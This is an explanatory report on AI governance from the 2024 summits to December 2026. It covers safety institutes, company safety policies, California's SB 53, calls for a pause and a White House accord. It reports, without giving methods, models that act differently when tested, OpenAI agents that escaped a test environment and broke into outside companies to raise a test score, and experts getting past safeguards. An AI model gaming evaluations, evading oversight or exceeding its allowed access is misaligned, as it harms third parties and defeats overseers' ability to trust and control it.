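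| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India, sign a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI | The United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries endorse a declaration on spreading the benefits of AI | None of the leading AI powers refused |

The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

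The hosts' interests explain much of the change in emphasis. President Macron used the Paris summit to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI. India wanted poorer countries to get computing power, data and systems that work in their languages. President Trump had taken office three weeks before the Paris summit and had already revoked his predecessor's order on AI, so the United States, home to most of the leading developers, no longer wanted a summit about the dangers of AI. The new agenda also included some of what Bletchley's critics had asked for, but it reduced the discussion of catastrophic risk.

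The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which is voluntary and contains few commitments. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government rejected global governance of AI. Developers also made new promises in New Delhi to share statistics on how people use AI and to test models in more languages, but neither promise concerned the models' dangerous abilities.

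### The institutes change their names

The British AI Safety Institute at first struggled to get access to models before their release. In April 2024 Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have given it any, although several companies at Bletchley had welcomed government testing. Access improved in August, when the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it examine their major new models before and after release. By the end of the year the two institutes had jointly tested one model from each company.

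Britain and the United States then dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes. On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre kept its agreements with companies and began to test Chinese models. An international network of such institutes dropped "safety" from its title in December 2025.

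The testing changed less than the names did. By the end of 2025 the British institute had examined more than 30 models, and its experts had found a way round the safeguards of every system they tried to break. But the best safeguards had improved, and breaking them took experts hours rather than minutes.

Neither institute gained the power to demand a model or stop its release. Kyle had called for binding requirements while in opposition. His party won the July 2024 election, but by the end of 2025 his government had introduced no law on frontier AI. In the United States, a single model did more than any summit to involve the government. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. This pushed the Trump administration into an "unprecedented role as industry gatekeeper",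 according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), but testing remained voluntary. In June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still asking for Trump's executive order on AI to go further and make tests mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

### The scientific report

The report that Britain commissioned from Yoshua Bengio at Bletchley became a regular publication, the International AI Safety Report. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, with two shorter updates between them. About 100 independent experts write each full edition under Bengio. An advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations comments on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. Governments therefore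 can't control the report's content as easily as that of a summit statement, from which any of them can strike out a sentence.

The second edition found that AI had improved fastest in mathematics, programming and work that a model carries out on its own. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Its most troubling finding for Bletchley's plan was that test results from before release did not reliably predict how a model would behave in use. Some models could detect when they were being tested and act differently, so a government that relies on pre-deployment testing may see a model behave better than it will after release.

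The United States declined to back the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, although it had supported the first. The report was meant to give countries that disagreed about regulation a shared set of facts. The refusal weakened that purpose, though it did not change the evidence.

### Company safety policies after Seoul

Twelve companies had published safety policies by the end of 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mistral and Zhipu were among the signatories that missed the Paris summit deadline, and nobody penalised them.

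Under most policies, the company lists a few abilities that would be dangerous, such as giving expert help with biological weapons. It tests its models for these abilities at intervals and promises stronger safeguards and tighter security if a model reaches one. The policies are much more specific than the AI principles of the previous decade, so an outsider can see which precaution a given result calls for and ask whether the company took it.

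Companies also loosened their policies as competition increased. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more powerful models whenever its safeguards were inadequate, arguing that stopping alone would achieve little while others continued. That promise had been the industry's closest equivalent to the biologists' moratorium. Anthropic instead promised to publish regular reports on its models' risks and have outsiders review them.

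The outsiders came from METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR (2026) first examined Anthropic's February argument about the danger of a model automating AI research, then issued an updated review, expecting the company to change its public text. An August report from Anthropic covered three dangers: misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons.

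In October METR reviewed the misalignment section of the report, in which Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe as of July 2026 as low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mostly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk. METR also thought, based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

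This was a real check, since METR saw confidential material and published an unwelcome opinion of it. It is also worrying, because a safety case that depends on the models being weak stops being valid as they improve. METR also had access only because Anthropic allowed it, and a developer with more to hide does not have to invite a reviewer.

### California makes companies keep their word

In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it judged models by their size rather than by how people used them. On 29 September 2025 he signed a narrower bill, SB 53, which Anthropic had supported. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

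The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the figure in the EU's AI Act. Its heavier duties fall on those with revenue of more than $500 million a year. Such a company must:

1. publish a safety policy, including its thresholds and precautions, and follow it;
2. publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model, and say how far outside evaluators took part;
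3. report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, and tell an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger;
4. refrain from punishing employees who report catastrophic risks.

Suppose a company's policy rules out releasing a model that can guide a novice through making a pandemic virus, unless tested safeguards block the instructions. Its own tests show that the new model can do this and that the safeguards fail. If the company releases the model anyway, it has broken its policy, and the state's attorney general can sue. Publishing a misleading account of the risk is a separate violation. The company could instead rewrite the policy first and then release the model lawfully, though it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. No official has to approve the release in either case.

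SB 53 turned the Seoul commitments into law almost as the companies had written them. A company could previously ignore its own policy quietly, but now it must follow the policy or change it publicly. The legislature let companies choose their own thresholds, so a company with a lax policy faces less legal risk than one with a strict policy. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic later proposed a federal law with penalties that would be tied to a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

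New York adopted a similar law in December 2025. That month President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws on AI, arguing that fifty sets of rules would burden the industry. The companies also disagreed about whether a federal law should replace state laws. OpenAI published its own proposal for federal rules in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) noted that OpenAI had worked out how to replace state law in far more detail than the measurements, thresholds and assessors that the federal rules would need. Anthropic wanted the state laws to stand until Congress passed something at least as strict as Anthropic's own plan. In July representatives from both parties introduced a House bill for audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026), but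 Congress had passed no such law by December.

### New calls for restraint

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at essentially all mental work. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not.

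The request was easier to define than the six-month pause of 2023 in that it left existing models and most research alone, but harder in that nobody knows which training run would cross the line. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Thierer and Thielman of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, replied in *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) that enforcing such a ban would mean "comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computation". Their paper is a polemic, but it identifies a real problem, since a government cannot enforce a ban on a kind of training unless it can see who is training what.

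By then AI companies were also calling for restraint. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic asked for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. It disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of its code and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents had been trying to get a higher score on an internal test, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

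A week later, employees of the leading companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 had signed by the next day, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted by CNN. They wanted the means to slow down if necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

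That made the letter more practical and easier to sign than the 2023 letter. A pause fails if no company can see whether its rivals have stopped, so the tools have to come first. But the companies did not all support their staff. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that his rivals' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

### Amodei's proposals

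In September, Amodei (2026) went further than the letter, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. His second was that in the break-in at Hugging Face, a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

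Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same continuing access that employees have, as banks sometimes do for their regulators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

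He also explained why he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023. He argued that the models of that time could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good argument about laboratory research on alignment, but the signatories of the 2023 letter had also wanted time for shared safety protocols and independent audits. Neither needed stronger models, and both were still on Amodei's list three years later.

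In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five elements for legislation:

- risk assessments;
- testing and auditing;
- evaluators working inside companies;
- a "speed limit" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement;
- powers to pace the frontier as a whole.

Under the speed limit, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could also block training that it found too risky. Anthropic already follows a 14-day version, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*. The gap is a fair measure of how much less a company will do alone than it says all companies should do together. Amodei still rejected a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

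The speed limit would put a number on the strict control of self-improving systems that the 2017 Asilomar principles had left undefined.

### The objections of David Sacks and President Trump

David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, replied to the September essay that Amodei should go ahead if he wanted to slow the frontier, since "you guys are the frontier". He also said Amodei should stop pretending to need anyone's permission. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, records the exchange and adds that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, also opposed a moratorium that weekend and said that safety was the companies' responsibility.

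Sacks had a point, because a company that believes its own warnings could sell its existing models and delay the next. Anthropic was then a leading AI developer and was preparing to sell shares to the public. But one company's restraint does not slow the others, and competitors need permission to agree to hold back a product, since such an agreement may break competition law.

Sacks's second objection was to the details. In October he wrote that a draft safety bill written by Anthropic would cover any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and so "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He granted that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He is right that a fixed threshold would cover more companies over time, because computing gets cheaper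 every year and start-ups will later be able to afford training runs that only a few giants can afford today. California's legislators reduced the problem by adding a revenue threshold, and a federal law could do the same.

Sacks also called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in December. He meant that an established company would write rules its smaller rivals could not afford to follow. Critics of the industry share this suspicion, which is reasonable whenever a company drafts its own regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry police itself and thought Amodei already had too much power. Unlike Sacks, who would leave the decision with each company, Karpf would take it away from all of them.

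President Trump rejected the September call for a slowdown mainly on the grounds that Chinese developers would not wait. In November he told Reuters that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind. He also vowed not to "stifle" a technology that he expected to outdo the Industrial Revolution. Amodei also fears losing to China and supports restrictions on selling chips to it, but he thinks the United States could keep its lead in a coordinated slowdown. His plan depends on checks that China might refuse, and he concedes that verifying compliance would be hard. Trump has not ruled out all cooperation, and in September his government set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

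Trump's alternative was a promise from the companies. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use.
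2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside assesses the controls.
4. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The accord improves on the promises that companies made to the White House in July 2023 by adding auditors. It also asks companies to make sure their models do not break into other systems, a danger that had become real since then. But the auditors report to the company's own board, and the accord created no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Sacks announced that the companies were accepting responsibility. Amodei signed but said it was only "a start".

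Trump signed an order the same day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents this as the start of a new era. The change does not help the debate about risk, because Sanders and Casar had proposed to ban superintelligence only days before, and federal officials were now supposed to use that word for ordinary chatbots. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies still wrote "AI" in December. Trump told reporters that month that the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

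Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, judges that Amodei's November proposals were coldly received outside Anthropic. Their prospects depend on the new Congress, which Democrats will control from January 2027 after winning both houses in the November elections, but any bill has to survive Trump's veto. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, expects the veto to favour a light law aimed at a few core concerns.

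### Findings that two companies withheld

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers had been testing the capabilities of unreleased models. The companies said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that the flaws lay in the underlying mathematics, had always existed and posed no immediate threat to the public. They had told the American government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

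This was a change of practice. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had publicly described how a model found better attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Those attacks affected no system in use. The December weaknesses concern cryptography that people rely on now, so publishing the method could have helped attackers.

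The decision began much as the biologists' moratorium of 1974 did, with the researchers closest to the work seeing a danger before any law dealt with it, voluntarily holding something back and saying so publicly. Both groups also meant to allow time for a technical remedy. The biologists wanted weakened bacteria, and the companies want everyone to move to newer encryption standards based on different mathematics. The companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

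The biologists postponed experiments and published a list of them, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI finished their research and withheld the results. The atomic physicists of 1939 are a closer precedent. The companies argue against slowing such work because adversaries could make the same discoveries and defenders need to hear of them early. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause their research on cryptography, but the companies' statement announced no pause.

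The companies had good reason for secrecy, because naming a weak algorithm would tell attackers where to look, whereas naming a type of experiment in 1974 did not help anyone cause an epidemic. People can also protect themselves without knowing the flaw, by adopting the new standards. But they cannot judge how urgent the move is, and officials gave them mixed signals. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) pointed out that on 2 December three federal agencies found no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate notice from the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat". Bitcoin owners did not learn whether the mathematics behind bitcoin's signatures was among the weak kinds.

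Unlike Berg's group, the two companies spoke only for themselves, and they set no date or condition for publishing. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which American officials had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Other cryptographers have to take it on trust until the companies publish or someone else finds the same flaws.
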